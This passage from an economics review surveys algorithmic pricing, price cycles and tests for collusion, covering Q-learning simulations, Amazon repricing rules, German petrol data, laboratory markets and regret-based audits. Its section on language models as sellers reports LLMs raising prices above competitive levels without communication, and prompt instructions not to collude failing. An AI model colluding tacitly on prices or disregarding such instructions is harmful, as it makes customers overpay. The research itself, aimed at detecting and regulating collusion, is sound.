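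Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs studied by Asker and co-authors also explored differently, going through prices mechanically, whereas their own pick prices at random. They maintain that with random exploration, programs that update one price at a time do learn genuine collusion. This defends the original result but does not challenge the effect of full updating. So whether Q-learners collude depends partly on whether sellers can estimate the profit from prices they did not charge, which a firm with a decent model of demand can do.

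Abada and Lambin changed only how the programs explore. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) reports that collusion disappears from the Calvano market if an exploring program charges the Nash price instead of a random one. Few real sellers could follow that rule, since they would have to know the Nash price already. But the result shows that random exploration helps produce the high prices, as well as helping the programs learn about them.

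### Q-learners that never stop exploring

Carissimo and colleagues studied what happens when exploration does not fade, using a routing game instead of a market. A hundred drivers choose between two ordinary roads and a shortcut that uses the congested part of both. The shortcut is never slower than the ordinary roads, so in the Nash equilibrium everyone takes it, and every trip takes 2 units of time. If half the drivers took each ordinary road, every trip would take 1.5 units, but any one driver could then cut their time to about 1 by switching to the shortcut. Closing the shortcut would make everyone faster, which is known as the Braess paradox.

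The drivers are Q-learners without memory of past traffic. Each keeps one estimate per route. Over 100,000 rounds, it takes the route with the best estimate 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Carissimo and colleagues ran every combination of settings 40 times.

Play did not settle. Average travel cost fell suddenly from near the Nash level, rose slowly as drivers returned to the shortcut, and then fell again, much like an upside-down Edgeworth cycle. Over time, drivers' average travel cost was lower than in equilibrium. The equilibrium here is inefficient, so moving away from it can help everyone, whereas fluctuations in the Hedge routing games raised drivers' average cost because the equilibrium there was already efficient.

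Carissimo and colleagues trace the cycles to outdated estimates. A driver on the shortcut learns nothing about the ordinary roads, so its estimates for them reflect the traffic when it last used them. Once the shortcut fills up, those old estimates can make the ordinary roads look better to many drivers at about the same time. They leave together, the shortcut clears, and the few who try it again find that it is fast.

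The learning rate α determines how well this works. With α around 0.6 to 0.8, cycles were short and average travel cost was lowest. With α = 0.01, cycles were long and drivers spent more time near the Nash outcome. Average costs rose when drivers also updated their estimates for routes they had not taken. When they updated those estimates as fast as the estimate for their own route, the cycles could disappear.

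Next, Carissimo and colleagues asked whether the designers of these programs would choose the settings that are best for the group. They gave 99 drivers the same learning rate and varied the hundredth driver's. If everyone else used 0.6, the hundredth driver did best with about 0.01, because a slow learner averages out the noise that fast learners create. If everyone else learned very slowly, a fast learner did best, because it could exploit gradual changes in traffic. They found no learning rate or exploration rate that every designer would be content to use if the others did too. A driver also always gained by using feedback about other routes, although this hurts the group when everyone does it.

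For pricing, this would make profitable cycles fragile, since each firm would want to change its own program's settings. Carissimo and colleagues also suggest that price cycles with high averages are evidence that designers have colluded on the settings. That inference rests on a conjecture, because they ran no pricing simulations. They expect Q-learners with constant exploration to cycle in Bertrand competition, but they call this an open question. Incentives could also differ, because one driver in a hundred barely affects traffic, while one seller in a duopoly is half the market. Firms that rent the same repricing tool might share its default settings without any agreement. And in the market with loyal customers, the learners cycle at a profit because of how demand works there, not because of how anyone chose the settings.

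### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no training period in the market, because it can propose a price from a prompt that describes the task. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested GPT-4 in the same logit duopoly. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, each model had an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a table of recent prices and short notes it had written to itself. Prices rose above the competitive level well within the 300 rounds, without any communication between the sellers. Seemingly harmless details of the prompt affected how high prices went. The notes often mentioned a wish to avoid price wars.

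Lee extended the design to four sellers and to models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee used each company's cheapest model and set its reasoning as low as the settings allowed. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. Lee counted a run as settled if prices moved in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

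| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

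These results depend largely on where prices started and when they stopped moving. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both far above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for up to 30 rounds and mostly stopped changing. In four of the all-Gemini runs, however, prices stayed at 3.00, where so few customers buy that each seller earns less than half its Nash profit. The models' notes in those runs described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

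Sellers showed little sign of systematic punishment once prices had frozen. A Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude seller only 18 per cent. Yet undercutting was profitable. With three rivals at the monopoly price, a seller that dropped to 1.50 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The DeepSeek sellers took some advantage of this, charging about six cents less than the Gemini sellers in the markets they shared and earning more. These outcomes count as collusion if high prices are enough. Under Harrington's definition, the case for collusion is much weaker than for Q-learning, and Lee did not run a forced-deviation test, which might settle it.

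The GPT markets failed to settle for a reason unrelated to step sizes. GPT sellers kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals' latest prices, and their notes contained no profit calculations, so the market followed whichever seller had moved last. In 14 of the 20 all-GPT runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, and in two they fell below cost. Adding two GPT sellers kept nearly every market from settling. Across all the combinations, 11 of 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it. It is unknown whether the drift is technically chaotic, and some of the movement is noise because the models' output is partly random.

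Mixing models had no consistent effect on profits. Markets tended to be more profitable than expected with two Gemini sellers and less profitable than expected when Claude was paired with DeepSeek or GPT, but with 20 runs each, none of these differences is statistically significant after Lee's main correction for multiple testing. Lee also reports a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors, in which pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose quantities. Pairs from different companies colluded about as much as identical ones. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but telling the models in the prompt not to collude did not.

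These are all small, cheap models, and Lee expects the ranking to become outdated quickly. The all-GPT market is still a warning against treating unstable prices as a sign of competition. Its prices never settled and its sellers earned less than at the Nash equilibrium, but its customers were about as badly off as under a monopoly.

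## Prices in real markets and in the laboratory

Researchers who simulate a market know each seller's learning rule and step size because they wrote the program, but in a real market they usually see only the prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available.

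It is often unclear whether a pricing program learns at all. According to The Sling, an online publication on economics and competition policy, repricing tools for Amazon sellers use fixed if-then rules, machine learning or both. The 2015 estimate for Amazon's top products by Chen, Mislove and Wilson measures how common pricing software was, but doesn't show how much of it learned. Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning.

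Vendors of petrol-pricing software advertise neural networks and "superhuman expertise" but explain little about how their products work. The Danish company a2i Systems published more than most. Its program collects data on prices, sales, traffic and weather, uses a neural network to predict outcomes, then sets a price. Assad, Clark and colleagues (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2021) could not tell from this description how the program learns, and they found no mention of it experimenting with prices. A program that only adapts to rivals' past behaviour and maximises current profit cannot learn to sustain collusion by threatening rivals, so these missing details matter.

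We cannot use prices to test a prediction about fixed-step Hedge unless we also know the algorithm's formula and step size. Prices can still show whether markets cycle, and sometimes why.

### Rules that reset the price

The clearest field evidence of cycles among pricing programs comes from Amazon. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses an event study to measure how prices change when a seller switches on a repricing tool. It compares each offer's price before and after the switch, allowing for the offer's usual price and for anything that moved all prices on the same date. Sellers who adopted the tools cut their prices by 16.93 per cent, and market prices fell by 9.67 per cent.

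Musolff's online appendix shows how the fall unfolded. The table gives price changes in log points, which are close to percentages. The Buy Box is the offer a customer gets by clicking Amazon's main purchase button.

| Days after switching on | Seller's own price | Lowest price for the product | Seller's share of time in the Buy Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 | +0.1 | +5.7 percentage points |
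| 5 | −9.2 | −1.5 | +9.9 |
| 15 | −12.7 | −4.6 | +11.3 |
| 30 | −14.7 | −6.5 | +9.5 |
| 60 | −16.7 | −9.7 | +9.1 |

Sellers first came down to the lowest price already on offer, and the lowest price itself started to fall only later. Sellers chose when to switch on the tool, so something else could have changed at the same time, but their prices were flat over the two weeks before.

To escape such price wars, repricing companies developed "resetting" rules, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage rivals to follow. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. The resetting seller's highest price rose by about 13 per cent on the first day, but rivals' highest prices had barely moved after 30 days. They were about 3 per cent higher after 60 days and 8 per cent higher after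 90. In more crowded markets, the effect on rivals was weaker and less clear.

These cycles come from the design of the rules. Musolff collected screenshots from popular repricing tools and found that all of them offered undercutting and most offered resets. The seller enters a minimum price, a maximum price and the amount by which to undercut, then chooses what happens when a rival reaches the minimum, with a jump to the maximum as one option. One company sells a "Yo-Yo" rule, and in its example the price rises to the maximum for 20 minutes in every 180. The prices of some offers rise every night between 2 and 5 am Chicago time and fall again in the morning.

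Suppose two sellers take turns undercutting each other by 0.05, but one resets to its maximum price of 0.70 whenever the next cut would take it to its minimum of 0.30. The resetting seller charges 0.70, its rival 0.65, the resetting seller 0.60, and so on until the rival charges 0.35. The resetting seller then returns to 0.70, and the rival follows to 0.65. Neither seller's program uses its profits to set prices, and neither has probabilities to update or a step size, so there is no learning process that could be unstable.

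#### Cycles at the monopoly price

Musolff also asked which minimum and maximum a profit-seeking seller would choose. In the model, each seller commits to a type of rule and then picks its settings. The cheaper seller gets all the customers. If one seller undercuts and the other resets, prices cycle around the monopoly price.

For example, suppose total sales are 1 minus the lowest price and there are no costs, so the monopoly price is 0.50. If a reset takes as long as cutting the price by 0.05, the model gives a cycle from about 0.70 down to 0.30. The price averages 0.50 on the way down, and together the sellers earn about 94 per cent of monopoly profit, so customers would gain almost nothing from the cycling.

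The result requires one seller of each type. Two undercutters drive the price down to cost, and so do two resetters if resetting is quick. Several undercutters in one market keep following each other's low prices and ignore the reset. If a fraction γ of sellers undercut, the rest reset, and they meet in random pairs, the average price exceeds cost by a fraction 2γ(1 − γ) of the gap between cost and the monopoly price, which is at most half the gap.

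Cycles can also disappear without a return to competition. If a slightly lower price wins only some of the customers, the resetter may earn more by staying near the monopoly price and letting its rival charge slightly less. In one of Musolff's examples, this happens when the undercutting step is smaller than 0.17. Two sellers who match each other's prices may also end up at the monopoly price, and an outsider who did not know their costs could mistake the steady price for a competitive one.

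Cycling was still relatively rare in the data, although every product in the sample had at least one seller using a repricing tool. Musolff counted a cycle only if prices fell in at least seven steps without any rise, returned to a similar peak, and did this at least four times in a row. These strict criteria were meant to avoid false alarms. They suit programmed resets but would miss many of the irregular paths that chaotic learning produces, so a low count is not evidence that learning in these markets is stable.

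### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, but not what software they use. Assad and colleagues therefore inferred which stations had adopted pricing algorithms from the stations' pricing behaviour. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in each station's number of price changes per day, the average size of those changes, and the time it took to respond to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks of each other.

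This gave 3,323 adopters. More than half of the changes fell in the spring and summer of 2017, around the time trade publications reported that the software had become widely available. Among stations with a clear change in the relevant measure, price changes rose from six to nine a day on average, and response times fell from 64 to 54 minutes.

Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profit. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of other stations in its brand that had adopted, on the grounds that a brand's decision does not depend on one station's local conditions. They then compared postcodes with two stations:

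| Stations that adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | +3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change in their average margin either. If the software had merely forecast demand better, it should have helped them too. The pattern therefore suggests that the software weakened competition.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes ended with two adopters, and estimates vary between versions of the study. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise a later version that uses four markers instead of three, including responses to oil prices and to the weather. In that version, margins rose by almost 40 per cent in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted, while Bichler and colleagues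 cite 28 per cent for duopolies. The published paper, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), keeps the main finding that margins rise only if every station adopts.

Sources also disagree about who supplied the software. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted the a2i program, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany.

#### What a year's delay can reveal

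In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. Around the same time, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

The delay is evidence against the simple explanation that both stations installed a fixed rule matching every price cut, because the new behaviour should then have appeared at once. But people can also cause gradual changes. Managers may adjust the settings as they come to trust the software, and vendors may release new versions. One vendor says that 80 to 90 per cent of station owners leave the default settings alone, so some do change them. On Amazon, rivals took two or three months to respond visibly to resets,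 even though the resetting rules did not learn.

The delay also rules out slow learning like that in the best-known simulations, at least if the programs started untrained. At nine price changes a day, the Q-learners that Calvano and colleagues studied would have taken about 260 years on average to converge. Real programs can shorten this time by training on historical data first, as Clark and Ershov say the petrol software does.

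The step size can't be inferred from the delay either, because a small step with large profit differences can produce the same delay as a large step with small ones. Plain Hedge is also unlikely to explain the response to price cuts, because it does not take a rival's last price as an input.

The margins also do not show whether prices settled. Assad and colleagues averaged each station's prices over the day and then over the month, which is sensible for measuring margins but removes any cycle completed within a day. The 38 per cent increase in margins could reflect steadily higher prices or a cycle with a higher average.

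### Sellers who reprice at different speeds

Prices can also end up above the Nash level because one seller reprices faster than another. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers (data described in Brown and MacKay, 2019). Each retailer's software changed prices at regular intervals, but the intervals differed across retailers, and the faster retailers appeared to follow rules based on rivals' prices.

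The linear duopoly, where the Nash price is 0.40, illustrates the effect. Suppose one seller sets its price first, and a faster rival always charges its best reply. The slow seller knows that the rival will match a third of any price increase, so it does best by charging about 0.46, and the rival replies with about 0.42. The slow seller earns 0.146 and the fast one 0.158, while each would earn 0.144 at the Nash price. Neither seller punishes the other or needs to learn, but an outsider who compared these prices with 0.40 would still find a collusion index of about 0.1.

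Brown and MacKay prove that simple pricing rules can raise prices in competitive equilibrium and create lasting price differences between sellers. Evidence that prices rose after firms adopted software is therefore not enough to show that the software learned to collude.

Software may even lower some prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) combines a model of learning sellers with data on prices and an index of algorithm use. In the data, algorithm use raises prices less, or lowers them more, when consumers' search costs are higher. This fits the paper's model, but the index does not identify the learning rule or its settings.

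### A laboratory test of an unstable equilibrium

In the laboratory, researchers can choose a market whose equilibrium is unstable and watch what sellers do. Cason and colleagues recruited 233 people to set prices in 39 markets, all but one with six sellers. In nine markets the sellers were business professionals, many with experience of setting prices, and in the rest they were students. A computer simulated the buyers.

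Each market switched between conditions that make the equilibrium stable for learning sellers and conditions that make it unstable. The two sets of conditions differed only in how many prices buyers saw and how much it cost them to search for more. Buyers would pay at most 1.80 in both.

In an experiment by Cason and colleagues, sellers could move a slider to change their price at any moment during periods of 90 or 150 seconds. The experiment varied how fast prices moved to the chosen level and how much sellers could see. Some sellers saw their rivals' prices and a line showing what every possible price would currently earn, which is close to full feedback. Others saw only their rivals' prices, and a third group saw neither the prices nor the line.

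#### How the experiment measured cycles

A cycle is hard to see when six prices move at once, so Cason and colleagues reduced the prices at each moment to two numbers, the median and the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). These numbers trace a path when plotted against each other, and learning theory predicts that it will turn clockwise. In the predicted cycle, sellers undercut each other and bunch together at low prices, a few then jump to high prices, which spreads prices out, and the others follow.

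The researchers drew a line from the centre of the path to the horizontal axis and counted how often the path crossed it in each direction. Their rotation index is the number of clockwise crossings minus the number of anticlockwise ones, divided by the total. It is 1 if every crossing is clockwise and around 0 if the direction is random. They measured the size of a cycle by how far the clockwise crossings were from the centre.

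The results below are for sellers with full information and the fastest price changes:

| | Stable conditions | Unstable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who see one, two or three prices | 80%, 10%, 10% | 67%, 33%, none |
| Median price in equilibrium | 1.48 | 1.20 |
| Median price observed | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| Clockwise crossings per period | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Anticlockwise crossings per period | 2.7 | 2.0 |
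| Rotation index | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Size of cycle | 0.087 | 0.145 |

#### Which theory predicted the cycles

Equilibrium theory predicted average prices well under stable conditions and less well under unstable ones. But its prediction that the distribution of prices would stay the same over time was wrong in every treatment. Learning theory correctly predicted the direction of the cycles and that they would be larger under unstable conditions. It wrongly predicted that cycles would die out under stable conditions, where they continued with no sign of fading.

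One possible reason is noise, because a market that spirals back towards equilibrium will keep rotating if sellers keep disturbing it with random price changes. Rotation alone is therefore weak evidence of instability. The difference in size between the two conditions is better evidence, and it was statistically significant in all but one comparison, in which sellers had limited information and prices moved slowly.

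When sellers moved towards the price that was most profitable at the time, they usually stopped short of it, and they overshot by more than 0.05 in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. So the cycles did not come from oversized steps, unlike those in the road games. They are more like the cycles in the three-price market with loyal customers, which is unstable at any step size.

However, sellers did not behave like plain Hedge, whose phases in that market keep lengthening. Unstable laboratory markets with fast price changes averaged 3.4 clockwise crossings in the first half of a period and 4.0 in the second, so the cycles did not slow down. Learners who give recent experience more weight would produce this pattern. Cason and colleagues also report that, in their 2010 experiment with simpler games, the average that theory predicts for such learners matched play better than the Nash equilibrium did.

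Cycling was associated with higher prices. Under unstable conditions, the median observed price was 1.32, about a fifth of the way from the equilibrium median to the joint-profit-maximising price of 1.80. The cycles may not fully explain the higher prices, because sellers were slower to cut prices than to raise them. When a lower price would have earned more, they left their price unchanged 53 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent when a higher price would have earned more.

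The main results held for professionals as well as students. They also held when sellers saw neither their rivals' prices nor the profit line, although the cycles were then less regular and somewhat smaller. This makes it less likely that the cycles depend on unusually good information.

The experiment cannot establish chaos because, as Cason and colleagues point out, counting crossings does not distinguish a limit cycle from some kinds of chaotic motion. Reducing six prices to two numbers can also make a path that never repeats look like a cycle. The sellers were people, so the results support the general theory of learning in unstable markets but do not show what step size a pricing program would need.

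### Telling the sources of cycles apart

Prices that fall step by step and then jump can come from a programmed reset, from an equilibrium in which cycling is each seller's best strategy, or from learning that does not settle. In the standard equilibrium model, by Maskin and Tirole (1988), two sellers take turns setting prices and undercut each other until the price is close to cost. Each then waits for the other to raise its price first, and chooses at random when to raise its own.

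| What to look for | Programmed reset | Equilibrium cycle | Unstable learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the jump | A set minimum price or time of day | A random decision to stop waiting | Poor profits at low prices |
| Who jumps first | The seller with the reset rule | Either seller | Whichever seller's estimates change first |
| Response to the same rival price | The same each time | The same, apart from deliberate randomness | Changes with experience |
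| Effect of a change in costs | None until someone edits the settings | A new cycle once sellers know of it | A gradual shift |
| Effect of a change in step size | Not applicable | None | Changes the cycle or ends it |

Musolff's data fit the first column best. The repricing tools cannot randomise prices or drop them suddenly to cost, so their users could not play Maskin and Tirole's strategies. The laboratory cycles fit the last column, since their size depended on whether the equilibrium was stable under learning. Petrol prices are harder to classify. They cycled in several countries long before the recent software, and a price series that rises sharply and falls slowly is consistent with all three explanations.

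Learned cycles can also look like programmed ones. Klein's Q-learners learned to undercut each other and then jump to a higher price, but they followed a fixed rule once they stopped exploring. After that, only the training history, or a check of whether a seller could profit by changing its strategy, would distinguish their cycles from programmed ones. On Amazon, a seller might revise the minimum and maximum prices every few weeks in response to profits, so a person is learning while the program follows a rule.

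An investigator with access to the software could usually identify the cause of a price cycle. The investigator could feed the program the same rival prices twice, with different profits in between. A fixed rule would return the same prices both times, whereas a learning program would not, unless it had stopped updating. If the program does learn, the investigator could then reduce its step size. A small enough step would end a cycle caused by overshooting, as in the road games, but would only slow the cycle in a market like the one with loyal customers.

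## Ways to test for collusion when prices do not settle

We can know why prices cycle without knowing whether the cycle is collusive. Researchers have several tests for collusion, but some work only if prices settle.

### Steady prices and average prices

The simplest test is to wait until prices stop moving and check whether they are above the Nash price. Cycles can make this test miss collusion or detect it falsely. Two sellers who alternate between 0.40 and 0.80 in the linear duopoly never settle, so the test would never count them as colluding, however much their customers overpay. In the market with loyal customers, Hedge sellers would meet Lee's 50-round criterion for settled prices during the 31,900 rounds in which both charge 1.00, although an even longer phase at 0.70 follows.

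The collusion index only requires an average that settles, even if prices do not. On a regular cycle, the average settles once the records cover many repetitions. In the market with loyal customers, the phases keep lengthening, so the profit index depends on when the investigator looks. It is 1 in phases when the price is 1.00, 0.24 when it is 0.70 and −0.31 when it is 0.48. The index also doesn't show why prices are high.

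### Forced price cuts on a cycle

Calvano and colleagues tested for collusion by forcing one seller to cut its price for a round and watching whether its rival punished it. When prices are steady, an investigator can compare the rival's price before and after the cut. When prices cycle, the rival's price would have changed anyway, so the right comparison is with the prices the sellers would have charged at that point in the cycle without the cut.

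The earlier example of two programmed sellers shows the difference. They undercut each other by 0.05 until one would reach its minimum of 0.30, and that seller resets its price to 0.70 instead. Suppose it has just reset to 0.70, and an investigator forces the other seller to charge 0.55 instead of 0.65. The resetting seller then drops its price to 0.50, when it would otherwise have dropped it to 0.60. Its response to the forced cut is therefore 0.10, the same size as the cut. Measured from its previous price of 0.70, the drop is 0.20, which looks like a harsh punishment.

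| Usual price | Forced price | Resetter's next price, usually | Resetter's next price, after the cut | Change in the undercutter's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.07 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.08 |

Whether undercutting pays depends on the phase. An investigator who tested only the last row would conclude that it doesn't, but it does in the other three rows. In the third row, the resetter even raises its price in response to the cut. So the investigator has to repeat the test at every phase.

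The measured profit from undercutting can also depend on when the comparison stops. In the first three rows, the cut permanently moves the cycle forward by two turns. In the first row, the undercutter's accumulated gain therefore keeps moving between 0 and 0.23. The table gives the average over a full cycle. For comparison, the undercutter normally earns about 0.15 per turn.

Programs that are still learning also learn from the forced price. Calvano et al. and Frick avoided this by freezing the learned strategies first, but a frozen program may not behave like one that keeps learning.

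### Forced price cuts under chaos

Under chaos, any small change alters the whole later path, whether or not anyone punishes. In Cheung and colleagues' quantity-setting market, for example, each of two identical firms follows the slope of its own profit, with a step of 0.75, so neither can threaten the other. Both start by producing 0.30. The table shows what happens if an investigator raises one firm's output to 0.31 for a single round and then lets its program continue from there.

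| Rounds after the change | Price without it | Price with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 4.03 | 3.79 |
| 6 | 3.63 | 2.62 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 4.30 |
| 9 | 2.01 | 0.51 |

After nine rounds the price is about half the unit cost of 1, which an investigator could easily mistake for a delayed price war.

The immediate response is still measurable because the two paths take several rounds to separate. But the punishments that Calvano and colleagues found lasted five to seven rounds, and by then the separation can hide them. Repeating the cut at thousands of points along the path and averaging the differences may help, because the chaotic differences should largely cancel while a systematic punishment would remain. If prices on separated paths vary with a standard deviation of 0.20, measuring the average response to within a standard error of 0.005 takes about 3,200 independent pairs of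 runs. That is feasible with copies of the software but hardly in a live market. If prices follow a regular cycle, past rounds at the same phase can replace the undisturbed path, but a chaotic market never returns to exactly the same state.

### Regret from a seller's own records

A regret test compares the seller's profit with what other prices would have earned in the same rounds, so it needs no second path. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) proposed such an audit. They define a seller as non-collusive if its prices are approximately best replies to the market it faces, and they measure any shortfall from that standard by swap regret, which they call calibrated regret.

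Swap regret can vanish even if prices never settle. In Hartline's example, two players in a version of rock-paper-scissors take turns making the best reply to each other. They repeat the same six pairs of moves forever, yet over a full cycle neither could gain by consistently replacing one move with another.

The audit has four steps:

1. For every round, the seller supplies the probability its program gave to each price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold. The regulator needs neither the source code nor the rivals' prices.
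2. The regulator estimates what each price would have sold in the way that Exp3 estimates payoffs, dividing the quantity sold by the probability of the price charged.
3. For each price, the regulator finds the replacement that would have added most to profit, and adds up these gains. The result depends on the seller's unit cost, which the regulator may know only within a range. It therefore uses whichever cost in the range gives the lowest regret.
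4. The regulator adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice a target level r.

With enough data, a seller very probably passes if its true regret is at most r and very probably fails if its regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost. Passing therefore means that the seller's prices were close to best replies for some plausible cost, but they could still have been high.

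#### Sellers who seem to have high costs

The generous treatment of costs can let a seller pass when it would fail at its true cost. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated two sellers using Q-learning without memory of past prices. The sellers mostly ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. If the maximum allowed regret were 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator thought 0.30 was possible.

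Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry, and that outside software suppliers could be required to log the costs entered into their programs. Both would help, but the first needs a case-by-case inquiry, which an automatic audit would ideally avoid.

#### How much data the audit needs

For k prices, a highest price of p̄, a permitted error probability of α and a smallest price probability of π, the refined version of the audit works as promised if the number of rounds is at least

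2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k·p̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

With 21 prices up to 1, a target regret of 0.05, an error probability of 5 per cent and random prices in a tenth of rounds, this comes to about 150 billion rounds. At one price change every ten minutes, collecting them would take nearly three million years. With only two prices, each charged at least a quarter of the time, the figure drops to about 406,000 rounds, or just under eight years.

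The formula gives a sufficient amount of data, so a better test might need less. But the margin of error in step 4 shrinks just as slowly, and even a seller with an estimated regret of zero needs a quarter of that number of rounds to pass. In the Q-learning simulation, which ran for a million rounds, the margin would be about 150 at 95 per cent confidence, although no seller could earn more than 1 per round. The simulation's regret estimates are useful for research, but no seller could have passed the formal audit. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales and that reducing the data requirement is an open problem.

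### Would a fixed-step learner pass?

The audit compares regret with a fixed threshold, so a seller's regret doesn't have to vanish. For the swap-regret version of Hedge, with full feedback and payoffs between 0 and 1, the usual derivation limits average swap regret after T rounds to

k · ln k/(ηT) + η/8

For a seller with 21 prices and a year of ten-minute rounds, the regret bound is about 0.025 at a step size of 0.1, well below a target of 0.05. At a step size of 1, the bound is 0.126, so it doesn't guarantee that the seller will pass, though actual regret may be much lower.

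Plain Hedge has no such general guarantee for swap regret. Its swap regret fades at any step size where it settles on a Nash price, but not in the market with loyal customers. When both sellers there charge 1.00, each could gain 0.10 per round by charging 0.70. During the phases at 0.70 and 0.48, the best replacement price would gain 0.04 per round. Average swap regret is therefore about 0.08 per round at the end of the long phase at 1.00, even though external regret is close to zero.

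Whether that is enough to fail the audit depends on the target. The audit measures sales as a share of the market, so with four customers the figure becomes 0.02. The sellers would easily pass at a target of 0.05, even though they charged the joint-monopoly price in 70 per cent of rounds. To fail them reliably, the audit would need a target of about 0.01, which requires 25 times as much data as a target of 0.05. Even then, a regulator who could not rule out a unit cost of 0.10 would find a regret of only about 0.01, because at that cost undercutting from 1.00 to 0.70 is no longer profitable.

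A more basic problem is that the original audit requires every price to keep a minimum probability, whereas Hedge lets the probabilities of unsuccessful prices shrink towards zero. Hartline and colleagues suggest that such a seller occasionally charge a random price, which adds a little regret. The refined audit drops the requirement. If a price has zero probability, the regulator assumes that it would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller does use, or to the whole market if there is none. But Hedge gives neglected prices tiny but positive probabilities, which make the margin of error enormous. Rounding them down to zero doesn't help a seller who charges only 1.00, because the regulator would then assume that 0.70 would have sold to every customer. In practice, a Hedge seller would still have to try other prices occasionally.

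A large step size makes it harder to audit a seller that has not recorded its probabilities. A regulator can estimate those probabilities from how often each price appears over a period, but only if they change slowly. Hartline and colleagues prove that this works for multiplicative weights with a small enough step size, but they leave open how to check from the data whether the step size is small.

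The audit also evaluates what happened in one run, not the algorithm itself. A seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program passes if the coin selects the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues defend this by arguing that no test of observable data could do otherwise. If a learner's long-run behaviour depends on where it starts, the same software could pass in one market and fail in another.

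### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that these tests can disagree in the all-or-nothing duopoly with fixed demand and no costs. One seller can use any no-regret learning algorithm. The other draws its price from the same distribution in every round, so it never reacts to its rival and cannot threaten it. Yet with a suitable distribution, both earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue.

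In the paper's calculations, the best distribution gives each seller about 1/e, or 37 per cent, of monopoly revenue. With a very fine menu and a top price of 1, this is the price distribution from the earlier example of two sellers who always charge the same price. The second seller charges the top price in 37 per cent of rounds and a price between 0.37 and 1 in the others. The learner then earns about 0.37 at every price in that range, so a tiny extra weight on the top price makes it prefer a price just below 1. At that price, the learner makes the sale in the 37 per cent of rounds when the second seller charges the top price. The second seller makes the sale in the other rounds, at an average price of 0.58.

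| Test | Result in this market |
|---|---|
| Steady high price | The learner's price is steady, the other seller's never is |
| Forced price cut by the learner | No response, so no punishment |
| Profit index | 0.74 |
| Regret | Near zero for the learner, about 0.63 per round for the other seller |

The second seller's regret is large because it could have undercut the learner in every round. But if it did, the learner would lower its price too. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that when the learner has vanishing swap regret, a fixed distribution of this kind is close to the best response among all algorithms. The learner has no reason to switch either, so the high prices can last.

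Two mean-based no-regret learners would reach competitive prices here, so the danger comes from the combination of algorithms. However, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues warn that the competitive result may not hold in richer market models.

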